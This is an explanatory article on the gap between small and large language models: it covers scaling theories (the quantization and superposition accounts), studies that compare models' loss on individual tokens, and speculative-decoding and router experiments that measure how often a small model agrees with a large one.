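Suppose task A makes up 60% of the examples and task B 10%, and the features in each task have strengths of 1, 1/4 and 1/9. Multiplying frequency by strength gives utilities of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.067 for A's features, and 0.10, 0.025 and 0.011 for B's. A network with room for two features learns two from A, even though the second only refines a task it can already do fairly well. A network with room for three also learns B's first feature.

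A task is complex if its strength is spread over many features. A network must make room for many of those features to do the task well, so a small network may do poorly on a complex task even when the task is fairly common. Huang's team tested this by giving the rarer tasks more features. In the widest range they tried, 2 features captured 90% of the simplest task, but the most complex one needed 12. Networks no longer learned features in order of frequency alone. For example, they learned the third feature of the rarest task before some weaker features of more common tasks. Utility, which accounts for both frequency and strength, still predicted the loss on each task.

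When every task has only one feature, the theory makes a more precise prediction, that a network should learn the kth most common task once its width reaches k. Huang's team trained networks of 17 widths, from 1 to 64, and found almost exactly that. Longer training did not help the narrow networks learn the remaining tasks. Their loss on those tasks stayed close to that of always guessing the average, even when the team extended the main experiment from 100,000 steps to a million.

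### Forgetting between sightings

A small network could represent any one of the tasks it failed to learn if it did not also have to learn the others. It fails because the tasks compete during training. Each step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the current examples, so an example of a rare task moves them a little towards that task, and the examples of common tasks that follow can move them back.

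A wide network rarely overwrites what it has learned from a rare task. It has already captured the useful features of the common tasks, so there is little left to correct, and further examples of those tasks barely change it. The next example of the rare task can then build on the last one. A narrow network still has features of the common tasks left to learn. Learning them overwrites what it learned from the rare task, so it starts from almost nothing at the next example.

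The effect is easiest to calculate for one neuron and two tasks. If the learning rate is η, each example of the common task multiplies the neuron's slight tilt towards the rare task by about 1 − 2η. At η = 0.01, 83% of the tilt is left after 9 such examples, but only 13% after 100. With a second neuron, each task can have its own.

To separate forgetting from rarity, Huang's team kept the total number of rare examples the same and changed only their spacing. They withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Every network retained less when the gaps were longer, but the narrow networks lost far more. Their knowledge of the rare task rose after each batch and fell to nearly zero before the next.

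A small model's gaps therefore depend on its training text as well as its size. A developer who wants a small model to learn a rare task can include more examples of it in the training text, and Huang's team suggests that this may be cheaper than training a larger model. But the model's capacity is still limited. In the regression experiment, a network could represent an additional feature only by dropping another, so a small model could learn any one of the rare tasks but not all of them together.

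### New tasks in OLMo models

Huang's team then looked for the same effects in real language models. They used the design of OLMo, an open family of models, and trained versions with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed invented tasks into this text at a controlled frequency.

The researchers assigned each of 100 random tokens a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two tokens are followed by a label that shows whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's. In the addition task, two tokens are followed by a third whose number is their sum, with any hundreds dropped. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The models trained on half of the pairs and were tested on the other half, so they could do well only by learning something about the hidden numbers.

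The frequency of examples ranged from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, the 50,000 batches contained 5,000 examples in total, so each training pair appeared about once among 210 billion tokens.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and also got the unseen pairs right. Addition was harder. Only the larger models learned to generalize, and only when the task was fairly common. That fits the idea that complexity matters, since comparison needs only a single ordering of the tokens, while the models that learned addition used several periodic patterns. But Huang's team did not vary complexity systematically, because they had no good way to measure it for a natural task.

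In one experiment, models that predicted ordinary text equally well differed clearly on a rare task, so an average loss can hide such a difference. The team compared models of different sizes at points when they had the same loss on ordinary text. When each batch contained ten or more examples of a comparison task, the models also had about the same loss on that task. With one example per batch, their losses on the task differed, as the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued to improve.

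In these models too, supplying 100 examples every 100 batches led to a higher loss on the task than supplying one in every batch. The team also measured interference in the neurons most involved in the comparison task, using the cosine similarity between the updates from ordinary text and the direction that matters for the task. A value of 0 would mean no interference and 1 a complete overlap. In the model with 20 million parameters, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with 1 billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly zero.

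A shortage of data probably does not explain the small models' failures. If the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on the full 210 billion tokens, it had 210 tokens per parameter, ten times Chinchilla's ratio, and the smaller models had even more per parameter. The main weakness of the evidence is that the tasks were artificial and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters. Huang's team also presents its explanation as one of several that could all be true, since larger models can also represent more and learn more from each example.

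### The rival hypothesis: slightly better everywhere

A larger model might instead be slightly better at predicting every token, except those that are already almost certain or impossible to predict.

The best-developed version of this idea starts from the way a model represents each token or concept, as a direction in a space. The number of dimensions in that space is the model's width, usually a few thousand. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, but the overlap causes some interference between concepts.

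Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied superposition in a toy network that compresses its input to m dimensions and then reconstructs it. They varied the strength of superposition by changing a training setting. When superposition was weak, the network represented only the most frequent features, as in the quantization model. When it was strong, the network represented all the features, and the loss came from the overlaps between them. The average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the network's width halves the interference. The loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

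Real models look more like the second case. In four families of open models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the overlaps between token representations in the output layer shrank roughly as 1/m, and the loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. In later work, Liu adds a term for the number of layers and concludes that the loss should fall as N^(−1/3), close to Hoffmann's exponent. Predicting a specific exponent is an advantage over the quantization model, which can produce any exponent if one assumes the right frequencies. Liu describes the older theories as assuming that a model can hold only a limited number of items, and argues that a language model can hold all of them at once.

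The evidence is incomplete, however, because it treats vocabulary tokens as the features, and there are far fewer tokens (perhaps fifty thousand) than facts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that measurements of the output layer do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

Superposition may also make rare facts harder to recall. In the toy network, only about m²/2 features had nearly separate directions, where m is the network's width, and the less frequent features had to overlap more. A width of 4,096 gives 8.4 million such features, which is enough for a vocabulary but less than 1% of a billion facts. Smith and colleagues assume that a fact's signal grows with its frequency, that background interference shrinks as the model grows, and that the model can recall the fact only if the signal exceeds the interference. Under these assumptions,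 even a model that stores every fact in superposition could fail abruptly on rare ones.

Both hypotheses predict a power law, so the average loss cannot be used to distinguish them, but a token-by-token comparison of two models could. An even gap would appear on almost every token. But if the 1-billion-parameter model trails the 1-trillion-parameter model because it is missing items, and each missing item adds 5 nats to the loss where it is needed, the whole average gap of 0.325 nats comes from 6.5% of the tokens.

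The hypotheses also differ on how the loss on a single token should fall as models grow. It should fall in a step if the model has acquired a missing item, and gradually if interference has faded. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports steps. But a token that depends on many items would improve gradually under either hypothesis. Michaud and colleagues saw the loss on most tokens improve at several model sizes, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden steps.

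A more informative test is therefore to sort material by how often it appeared in training and check whether the gap between the models widens as frequency falls. Huang's OLMo experiment did this for two invented tasks, and the gap widened. Both hypotheses may also be partly right. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* presents a theory in which data can form separate clusters that a model learns one at a time, or one continuous surface that a larger model fits more closely everywhere.

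### Facts that depend on other facts

Many facts follow from others, but the billion-fact example treats every fact as independent. A model that stores a composer's birth date and age at death need not also store the year she died. Adding pairs of two-digit numbers gives 8,100 facts, most of them rare in text, but a single procedure produces them all, and predicting text often requires that procedure. Counting facts one by one therefore exaggerates what a small model must lack. The OLMo models that learned the comparison task could answer thousands of pairs they had never seen, because they had learned the underlying order.

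A skill can also be harder to learn because it depends on other skills. Michaud's team suggests that quanta may form a hierarchy, in which a model must learn some before others become useful. In that case, frequency alone would not determine the order of learning, and one missing skill could block many others.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies data that come from nested rules, somewhat like those of grammar. If there are v symbols, m ways of writing each one and L levels of nesting, a learner needs about v × m^L examples before the rules stand out from chance. With 20 symbols and 5 ways of writing each, three levels take 2,500 examples and five levels take 62,500. Deep structure can thus be expensive to learn even if all its parts are common. (The formula concerns the amount of data, and does not say how large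 the model must be.)

Some facts, such as the birthplace of an obscure chemist, can't be inferred from others, so a model can predict them reliably only by storing each one separately. If the argument from rarity is right, a small model should do worst on facts that are both rare and arbitrary, and on rare tasks with many parts. It may do much better on rare questions whose answers follow from common knowledge.

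## Which words in ordinary text large models predict better

Studies that compare large and small models token by token on human-written text find that models of all sizes soon learn the simplest grammatical words, and that the gap per word is wider on less common words. But common words are so numerous that they still account for more than half of the total gap in one comparison.

### Large models start out like small ones

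In 2022, Xia's team studied OPT, Meta's family of open models, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six used the same training text and tokenizer, so the team could follow a single token across sizes and through training. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity from 10% of the way through training onward, and sorted tokens into those a model was still getting better at predicting, those it was getting worse at, and those that had stopped changing. About 40% of tokens fluctuated too much to fit any group.

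The tokens whose predictions had stopped changing were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. If a token's predictions had stopped changing in the model with 1.3 billion parameters, they had usually stopped in the larger models too, but tokens that the largest model had finished learning were often still improving in the smaller ones. Models of different sizes also made similar predictions once training had brought them to the same perplexity. A large model therefore seems to pass through the small model's stage during training, so the order in which one model learns is a clue to what a smaller model will lack.

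Xia's team also generated text by favouring words to which a model with 125 million parameters gave a higher probability than one with 30 billion did. The results were grammatical but odd. For example, the method continued the opening "Fortunately, the day wasn't all" with "that great". During training, the probability that larger models gave to such text rose and then fell, while the smallest model's did not fall. The team concluded that small models already handle language well and that size mostly adds other kinds of knowledge.

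### Rare words and longer context

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, investigated why small models predict human reading times better than large ones do. They tested four families of models, from 70 million to 66 billion parameters, on about 121,000 words of English stories, newspaper editorials, short passages and an Agatha Christie novel. They then divided the words into five equal groups by how often they appeared in a separate collection of text.

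The gap between large and small models was widest on the rarest fifth of words and narrowed steadily towards the most common. Large models predicted rare words so well that their predictions underestimated how much those words slow human readers. Tokenization may explain part of the pattern, because a rare word often consists of several tokens and its loss is the sum of theirs, so small gaps on each token add up.

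In the first 256 training steps, Pythia models of every size mainly learned the most common words, and size made little difference until about step 1,000. From step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, the larger models kept improving while the smaller ones' progress slowed. Huang's OLMo experiment showed the same pattern on its invented tasks.

Large models may have an advantage because they make better use of distant context. A surname, for example, is much easier to predict if the model can use its appearance a page earlier. Oh and colleagues tested this by letting the Pythia models see only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens before each rare word. Every model did worse with less context, and the larger ones lost the most, which shows that they had relied more on distant text. But even with only nine tokens, they still predicted rare words better than the small models did. Better use of distant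 context therefore explains part of the advantage, and stronger associations between nearby words explain another part.

*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) similarly reports that the larger a model is, the less closely its loss on a word follows the word's overall frequency. This link was strongest in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, very early in training. A small model seems to rely more on how common a word is and less on what the passage is about.

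### How much of the gap lies on common words

A study of word frequency by Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, seems to contradict Oh's result. Kim compared models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones improved mainly on common words:

| Family | Gain on common words (nats) | Gain on rare words (nats) | Gain in overall loss (nats) |
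|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Much of the conflict comes from how the studies define "rare". Kim took a list of 333,333 English words and called the top 2,500 common and the last 10,000 rare. A word near the end of that list occurs about once in 100 million words. Oh's rarest group makes up a fifth of the words in ordinary prose, and nearly all of those words are far more common than that. Since the top 2,500 words make up about three quarters of ordinary text, most of Oh's rare words probably fall between Kim's two groups. The results would be consistent if larger models gain most on moderately rare words, which occur often enough for a large model to learn but too rarely for a small model to learn well.

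Kim's averages also appear to give every word on a list the same weight, so "the" counts no more than the 2,500th word. To see how much of the gap lies on common words in running text, one needs their share of the total loss. For OLMo-2, Kim reports that the 2,500 commonest words account for 71% of a total loss of 2.35 nats in the smaller model, and 72.5% of 2.12 nats in the larger one. The contributions to the gap are then:

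| Words | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 commonest | 1.67 | 1.54 | 0.13 | 57% |
| All others | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 43% |
| Total | 2.35 | 2.12 | 0.23 | 100% |

The 57% could really be anything from about 50% to 65%, because the published percentages are rounded.

If common words make up 75% of this text as well, the gap is about 0.18 nats per common word and 0.39 per other word. In geometric mean, the smaller model gives the correct word 84% as much probability as the larger model does when the word is common, and 67% as much when it is not. On these figures, Kim is right that common words account for most of the total gap, but the gap per word is more than twice as large for less common words, in line with Oh's result. Within the top 2,500 words, the gap is 0.32 nats when every word has equal weight, well above the 0.18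 in running text, where frequent words count more, so the gap must be smallest for the most common words.

A smaller model can predict some words better than a larger one. Magnusson and colleagues calculated the average loss on each vocabulary entry for Pythia models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model had a lower perplexity in every domain, but the smaller one did better on 8.5% of the entries in a collection of web pages and on 32.1% in a collection of tweets. This happened more often with rare entries, whose averages may come from only a few occurrences and so be mostly noise. But the smaller model also did better on about 10% of the common entries, where noise is a less likely explanation. One of these was the word "I", which occurred 14,703 times in one of the collections.

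The gap also varies by subject. Magnusson's team measured how quickly the loss fell in each domain as the Pythia models grew. It fell in all of them, and typically about twice as fast in the most improved domain of a collection as in the least improved. A small model therefore lags everywhere, but by different amounts. (The team had not checked whether Pythia's training data included the test text.)

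### One step per token

The question of whether a token's loss falls gradually or in a step needs many models and a separate curve for each token. Wang and colleagues did this in over 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and between 1 billion and 300 billion training tokens. They described the loss on each token by a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

loss = final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

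Here a is the amount of training, the amount of data or the size of the model. The token's "learning time", τ, is the value of a at which the loss has fallen halfway, and λ sets how sudden the drop is. If the loss on a token starts at 3 nats and ends at 1, it is 2.76 when a is 2/λ below τ, 2 when a equals τ, and 1.24 when a is 2/λ above τ. Outside that range, the loss changes little.

If the loss on every token drops along a curve of roughly the same shape, the average loss falls fastest when the most tokens are being learned. The average loss then follows a power law because of how learning times are spread, with many tokens learned early and ever fewer later. Wang's team tested this by replacing each token's curve with a single typical one and checking whether the spread of learning times alone could reproduce how fast the average loss fell.

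The team first tracked one 1.5-billion-parameter model through training on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the validation tokens into 40 groups by learning time, and the drop in loss had nearly the same shape in every group. The learning times roughly followed a power law, and the reconstructed loss curve closely matched the real one.

They then compared these learning times with three properties of the tokens:

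- The model learned frequent tokens early and rare ones late, and the trend held across the whole range of frequencies.
- It learned tokens later if predicting them well required more of the preceding text. The delay continued to grow even for tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context.
- It learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics and factual material, and finally questions and answers, explicit reasoning and code.

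This adds detail to Oh's result, which is based on five broad groups of words. It also links frequency and context again, this time in a training mix that includes Chinese, mathematics and code. But it describes when a single model learns a token, not how large a model must be to learn it.

To study how loss changes with model size, Wang's team trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. They measured size by the computation a model does per token, because some designs use only part of their parameters at a time. They fitted each token's loss as a function of size. As before, the loss on different tokens dropped at different sizes, the number of tokens whose loss dropped kept shrinking at larger sizes, and the reconstruction matched the fall in average loss.

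The team did not break down these size results by frequency, context or domain. The claim that rare tokens need larger models therefore depends on combining the order of learning Wang reported, Xia's finding that large models first repeat the progress of small ones, and Oh's direct comparison of sizes.

A close fit is weaker evidence for sudden learning than it may seem, because a sigmoid with a low λ slopes gently and can also describe a token that improves gradually. If the curves fit the individual tokens well, their average must also fit the average loss. The more informative result is that a single shape fits nearly all tokens. An artificial experiment also supports the theory. When the team trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. The spread of difficulty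 in the data therefore helps determine the shape of the loss curve.

The size experiment may also understate what the larger models would learn with more training, because it used only 10 billion training tokens. That is about 25 tokens per parameter for the smallest models but fewer than two for the largest, less than a tenth of Chinchilla's ratio. In Oh's Pythia results, the advantage of size had only begun to appear after 4 billion tokens.

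Nor does learning in steps mean that the gap sits in a few places. The median drop over training was only about 0.8 nats. The example of missing items in the previous section assumed 5 nats for each, which put the whole gap between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters on 6.5% of tokens. At 0.8 nats each, it would take about 40% of tokens to produce the same gap. (The median comes from training rather than from a comparison of sizes, and some drops are much larger.)

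Researchers can also use learning times to train small models faster. When Wang's team gave a 290-million-parameter model more of the text it was about to learn, its validation loss fell 11% faster. This does not show that such a model could eventually hold more knowledge.

### What word frequency leaves out

None of these studies ranks tokens by the gap in loss between two sizes of model, so they can't show how much of that gap the top 1% or 5% of tokens account for. Magnusson's team found that 5% of vocabulary entries account for about half of the total loss, but that figure is for one model's loss, not the difference between two. Those entries are mostly common words, whose losses add up because they occur so often.

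The closest measurement compares two ways of training a model, not two model sizes. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) tested models whose parameters started at smaller values than usual. Most of the improvement came from a minority of tokens. When the researchers sorted tokens into ten groups by difficulty, the gain was largest on fairly difficult tokens that depended on earlier context. It was smaller on the most difficult tenth, which were mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. If the same pattern holds between small and large models, the tokens with the highest loss are not the best ones for identifying what a small model doesn't know.

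Larger models' lower loss on ordinary text may also come partly from recognizing a style or format better, rather than from knowing more about the subject. Xia's team replaced tokens in a text with random ones, and larger models still had lower perplexity, even when every token was random. The team attributes this to larger models adapting better to whatever kind of text they are given. In 74 sets of multiple-choice questions, larger models gave higher probabilities to the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

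Rare words are also a poor guide to rare facts, because rare facts are often stated in common words. So some of the 57% of the gap that occurs on common words could come from rare facts.

A model's skill with rare words depends on more than its size and how often it has seen them. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with around 150 million parameters by asking which of two sentences used a word correctly. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, even on words that had occurred equally often in their training text. Evidently, learning more of the language helped them learn more from each occurrence. The models also differed much more on rare words than on common ones, although they were all about the same size.

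The evidence comes mostly from models that are small or old by current standards. Xia's largest model had 175 billion parameters, Oh's had 66 billion, and the largest in Kim's and Wang's studies had 6 or 7 billion. Oh's team also found very little difference among the largest models they tested, so the pattern on rare words comes mainly from the smaller ones. If predictions improve with model size in the same order that Wang's team found they improve during training, two much stronger models would differ less on vocabulary and more on code, reasoning and passages that depend on distant context.

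## How often a small model agrees with a large one as text is written

Researchers can also have a large model write text and check, at each token, whether a small model would have chosen the same one. This measures the small model's fidelity to the large one rather than its loss, and it shows where the two models disagree, which the studies of word frequency could not. A small model with similar training agrees with the large one on about nine tokens in ten, but they disagree on enough of the tokens that determine the direction of the reasoning to change the answers to many hard problems.

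### How speculative decoding works

Many of these measurements come from speculative decoding. A large model writes slowly, mainly because the hardware has to read its parameters from memory for every new token. Checking several tokens at once takes little longer than producing one, so developers have a small model write ahead:

1. The small model drafts a few tokens, often about five, one after another.
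2. The large model calculates its own probabilities at all of those positions in a single pass.
3. The large model goes through the draft in order. If it gives a drafted token a probability of P and the small model gave it Q, it accepts the token with probability P/Q, or always if P is larger than Q.
4. At the first rejection, the large model discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that the small model underrated, in proportion to P − Q. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token of its own.

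In the earlier sentence about the capital of Australia, the small model drafts "Canberra" 60% of the time, and the large model always accepts it. The small model drafts "Sydney" 30% of the time, and the large model accepts it with probability 0.08/0.30, which adds 0.08 to the acceptance rate. "Melbourne" adds another 0.02, for a total of 0.70. In the other 30% of cases, the large model replaces the draft with "Canberra", the only word that is less probable under the small model than under the large one. "Canberra" therefore appears 90% of the time, as it would if the large model wrote alone. Speculative decoding speeds up the large model without changing the probability of any word.

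In general, the small model drafts a token with probability Q and the large model accepts it with probability min(1, P/Q). Multiplying the two gives min(P, Q), so

acceptance rate = Σ min(P, Q)

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them. Since P and Q each add up to 1 over the vocabulary,

Σ min(P, Q) = ½ Σ (P + Q) − ½ Σ |P − Q| = 1 − total variation distance

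Anyone who runs speculative decoding thus gets a direct measurement of fidelity on the text that users actually ask for.

### Acceptance rates for ordinary small models

Meng (October 2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, measured acceptance on 500 competition mathematics problems, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. The large model was a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Meng paired it with two models of 1.5 billion parameters each, a DeepSeek reasoning model from the same family and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has no such reasoning training. Out of every five drafted tokens, the large model accepted on average 3.94 from the smaller DeepSeek model and 2.67 from the Qwen model.

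These counts understate the agreement, because one rejection discards everything after it. If every token has the same chance a of being accepted, the expected number accepted out of five is a + a² + a³ + a⁴ + a⁵. The sibling's count of 3.94 then implies that a is about 0.92, which agrees with Meng's direct measurement, and the other small model's count of 2.67 implies about 0.80. The two small models are the same size, so the difference must come mostly from their training. The small model without reasoning training overlaps with the large one by about 80%, and the sibling's training raises the overlap to about 92%, which removes roughly 60% of the remaining disagreement.

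Meng found that acceptance did not fall over the first 12,000 tokens of a chain of reasoning, although many developers believe it falls as the chain gets longer. This result excludes answers in which the large model got stuck in a loop of checking itself. Acceptance was slightly higher in the second half of an answer, by 0.01 for the sibling and 0.03 for the other model, partly because later text contains more routine calculation.

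The kind of token matters much more. The large model accepted at least 93% of the numbers and mathematical operators from either small model. On words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "however" and "check", it accepted 79% from the sibling and 44% from the other model. These words make up only about 0.85% of the text, so they account for roughly 2% of the sibling's rejections, and most of the rest must fall on ordinary words. Meng's conclusion that rejections concentrate on these words is therefore true of the rejection rate but not of the number of rejections.

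Counting only matching top choices can also understate acceptance. Suppose the large model gives two words probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the small model gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The overlap is 0.98, but the top choices differ. Meng saw this effect when raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before the models sample from them. As it rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of drafted tokens matching the large model's top choice fell from 0.917 to 0.836, while the overlap fell only from 0.927 to 0.915.

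Agreement also varies by subject. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) paired TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) with Llama 2 (7 billion). The average acceptance probability was 0.565 for chat, 0.538 for code, 0.532 for school arithmetic problems and 0.518 for algebra. It was highest for chat even though the large model's next-word predictions were least certain there, perhaps because both models tend to produce the same stock phrases.

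These averages are not comparable with Meng's, because the small model proposed several alternatives at each position and every alternative counted equally. In the Australian example, the unweighted average of the three acceptance probabilities is 0.49, although the overlap is 0.70. The models are also old and the answers stopped at 64 tokens, so the differences between subjects are more informative than the averages themselves.

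### Drafters that read the large model's internal states

Many current systems attach a small network, called a drafter, to the large model instead of using an ordinary small model. The drafter predicts the next few tokens from the numbers that the large model has calculated inside its layers. Drafters typically have 1–5% as many parameters as the large model. Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues (2026), in *LK Losses*, trained drafters for six large models. The table gives the average number of tokens per round, including the one that the large model always adds, when the drafter proposes seven.

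| Large model | Parameters | Chat | Code | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 3.48 | 4.52 | 4.02 |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 3.20 | 3.01 | 3.65 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 3.89 | 5.08 | 5.01 |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 2.69 | 2.44 | 2.81 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 3.18 | 4.42 | 4.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 billion | 3.88 | 4.64 | 5.51 |

If acceptance were equally likely at every position, these figures would correspond to rates between about 0.60 (gpt-oss with 120 billion parameters, on code) and 0.89 (DeepSeek-V3, on mathematics). The large model has already processed the text with all of its parameters, and the drafter only extrapolates from the result and could not write without it. These rates therefore don't measure how much of the large model's knowledge the drafter itself holds. Measuring what a small model knows by itself requires acceptance rates for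 separate models, such as Meng's.

Work on drafters shows that training a small network involves a trade-off between kinds of fidelity. Most developers train drafters to minimize KL divergence. Like the ordinary loss, this leads a small model to spread its probability widely, which somewhat reduces its overlap with the large model's predictions. Samarin's team gradually shifted the training objective from KL divergence to the overlap itself. For the Qwen3 drafter, the average over the three subjects rose from 3.77 to 4.08 tokens per round. There would be no trade-off for a network large enough to match the large model exactly, because both measures would be perfect.

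### One token in ten

An acceptance rate counts every mismatch, including those that don't change the meaning. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the mismatches that do. They used two DeepSeek reasoning models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. The large model wrote answers to about 2,000 questions, 7.6 million tokens in all. At every position, the team gave the small model the same preceding text and checked whether its top choice matched the large model's.

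Where the small model's token differed from the large model's, the large model continued from the small model's token to the end of the sentence. A third model then compared that sentence with the original and judged whether the difference changed the meaning, the logic or the conclusion. Writing "let us" instead of "let's" did not change any of these. Another case counted as a real divergence because the large model had originally written that 9999² was hard to calculate and that it should rewrite the problem, while the small model's token led straight into calculating the number.

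| Type of question | Tokens | Different top choice | Changed the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9 million | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 3.2 million | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 1.4 million | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 7.6 million | 10.8% | 4.9% |

Fu's small model agreed with the large one most on mathematics, where Abdellatif found the least agreement, so the ranking of subjects evidently depends on the pair of models. Fu's two models had both learned to write out long mathematical reasoning, which repeats many predictable numbers and phrases, whereas Abdellatif's were general chat models.

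The two models agreed on more than nine tokens in ten, but their final answers often differed. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, the large model solved 57% of the problems and the small one 12%. Fu's team reports that the models' answers differed on 45% of the questions, the minimum those two scores allow.

### How the differences compound

When the small model writes alone, its earlier mistakes affect what it writes next. If the chance of a meaningful divergence is 2.8% per token, as in mathematics, the probability that a passage of n tokens contains none is 0.972ⁿ, which is 24% for 50 tokens and 6% for 100. The first divergence comes after about 36 tokens on average.

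The large model's AIME answers averaged about 15,200 tokens, long enough for about 430 divergences. Many of these must be harmless, since the small model would never solve a problem if each one ruined its answer. A divergence can be harmless because there may be several routes to a solution, and because a reasoning model can notice and fix its mistakes.

The two scores give a rough idea of how many are fatal. Suppose that the small model can only solve problems that the large one can, and that each of the 430 divergences independently has a probability f of ruining the answer. The small model's score is then 57% × (1 − f)⁴³⁰. To get 12%, f must be about 0.0036, so only one divergence in about 280 is fatal. If another small model diverged half as often, it would score 26% by the same formula, and one that diverged a tenth as often would score 49%. (Real errors are not independent, and the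 small model's own answers were longer, so this is only an illustration.)

The calculation suggests that the small model would do much better if the large model wrote a few well-chosen tokens. Fu's team tested this by training a router, a network with 56 million parameters, to predict from the small model's output whether its next token would change the meaning. If the predicted risk was high enough, the large model wrote that token and the small model then continued.

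| | AIME | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 1.5 billion parameters | 12% | 10% |
| Small model with router | 55% | 46% |
| Large model, 32 billion parameters | 57% | 50% |

The other two tests cover programming and graduate-level science. The large model wrote 12.9% of the tokens on average, which recovered about 90% of the difference in average accuracy between the two models. When the team trained the router to flag every mismatch instead, accuracy on AIME was only 40%, even though the large model wrote slightly more of the text. Some of its tokens went to trivial changes, such as replacing "let us" with "let's", instead of to places where the small model needed help.

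The small model can evidently carry out many steps that it would not have chosen by itself. But the large model wrote around 2,300 of the 18,400 tokens in an average AIME answer produced with the router, and it had to read all the others to do so. The experiment shows where the small model falls short, but it doesn't show that the small model already has 90% of the large model's knowledge.

### Early decisions and planning words

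Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, studied text that the small model writes by itself. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics problems. At each token they calculated the cross-entropy between the two models, which is the negative log of the large model's probability, averaged over the tokens the small model might write.

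This disagreement was spread very unevenly across tokens, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.936. The coefficient is 0 when every token contributes equally and close to 1 when a single token contributes everything. It would be 0.936 if 6.4% of the tokens shared all the disagreement equally and the rest had none.

The figure probably overstates how concentrated the gap between the models is. Cross-entropy includes the small model's uncertainty, so it can be high even where the two models agree perfectly, if several next words are plausible. It is near zero where both models are certain, which is the case for much of any text. Cross-entropy would therefore be spread fairly unevenly across a text even if the two models were identical.

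The tokens with the most disagreement came early, most often about 5% of the way through an answer. They were also more likely than average to be planning words, such as "first", "let", "suppose", "but" and "wait". Among the tokens that Shen's team could classify as either planning or calculation, planning words made up 1.9% overall but 14% in the top 1% by disagreement.

The team then let the large model write a single token whenever disagreement rose sharply. Average accuracy rose from 13% to 29% when the large model wrote 4% of the tokens, and to 52% when it wrote 13% of them. The large model alone scored 78%. The choice of positions mattered, since accuracy was only 26% when the large model wrote a random 25% of the tokens, and no better when it wrote the opening of each answer.

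Measuring disagreement takes a lot of compute, since both models have to run at every step. The small model's uncertainty was an even better signal for when the large model should step in. Having the large model step in at just the 8% of tokens where the small model's probabilities were most spread out was enough to reach 66%. Fu's team likewise found that the small model was much less certain at divergent tokens than elsewhere.

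### Size or training

Shen's comparison mixes the effects of size and training, because the small model was a base model while the large one had also been trained to reason at length. A small reasoning model with the same 0.6 billion parameters scored 43%, so later training alone accounts for 30 of the 65 points between the two main models. Shen's team also paired a base model with a reasoning model, both Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 5% to 55% when the reasoning model wrote 20% of the tokens, compared with 65% when it wrote all of them. Correcting a small share of tokens can therefore close most of the accuracy gap between two models of the same size.

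Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with three 1.5-billion-parameter models: a base model, an instruction-following model and a reasoning model. Well into an answer, the base and instruction-following models each disagreed with the large model's top choice on about 30% of tokens. The small reasoning model disagreed far less often from the start. As in Meng's experiment, much of the disagreement came from a difference in training.

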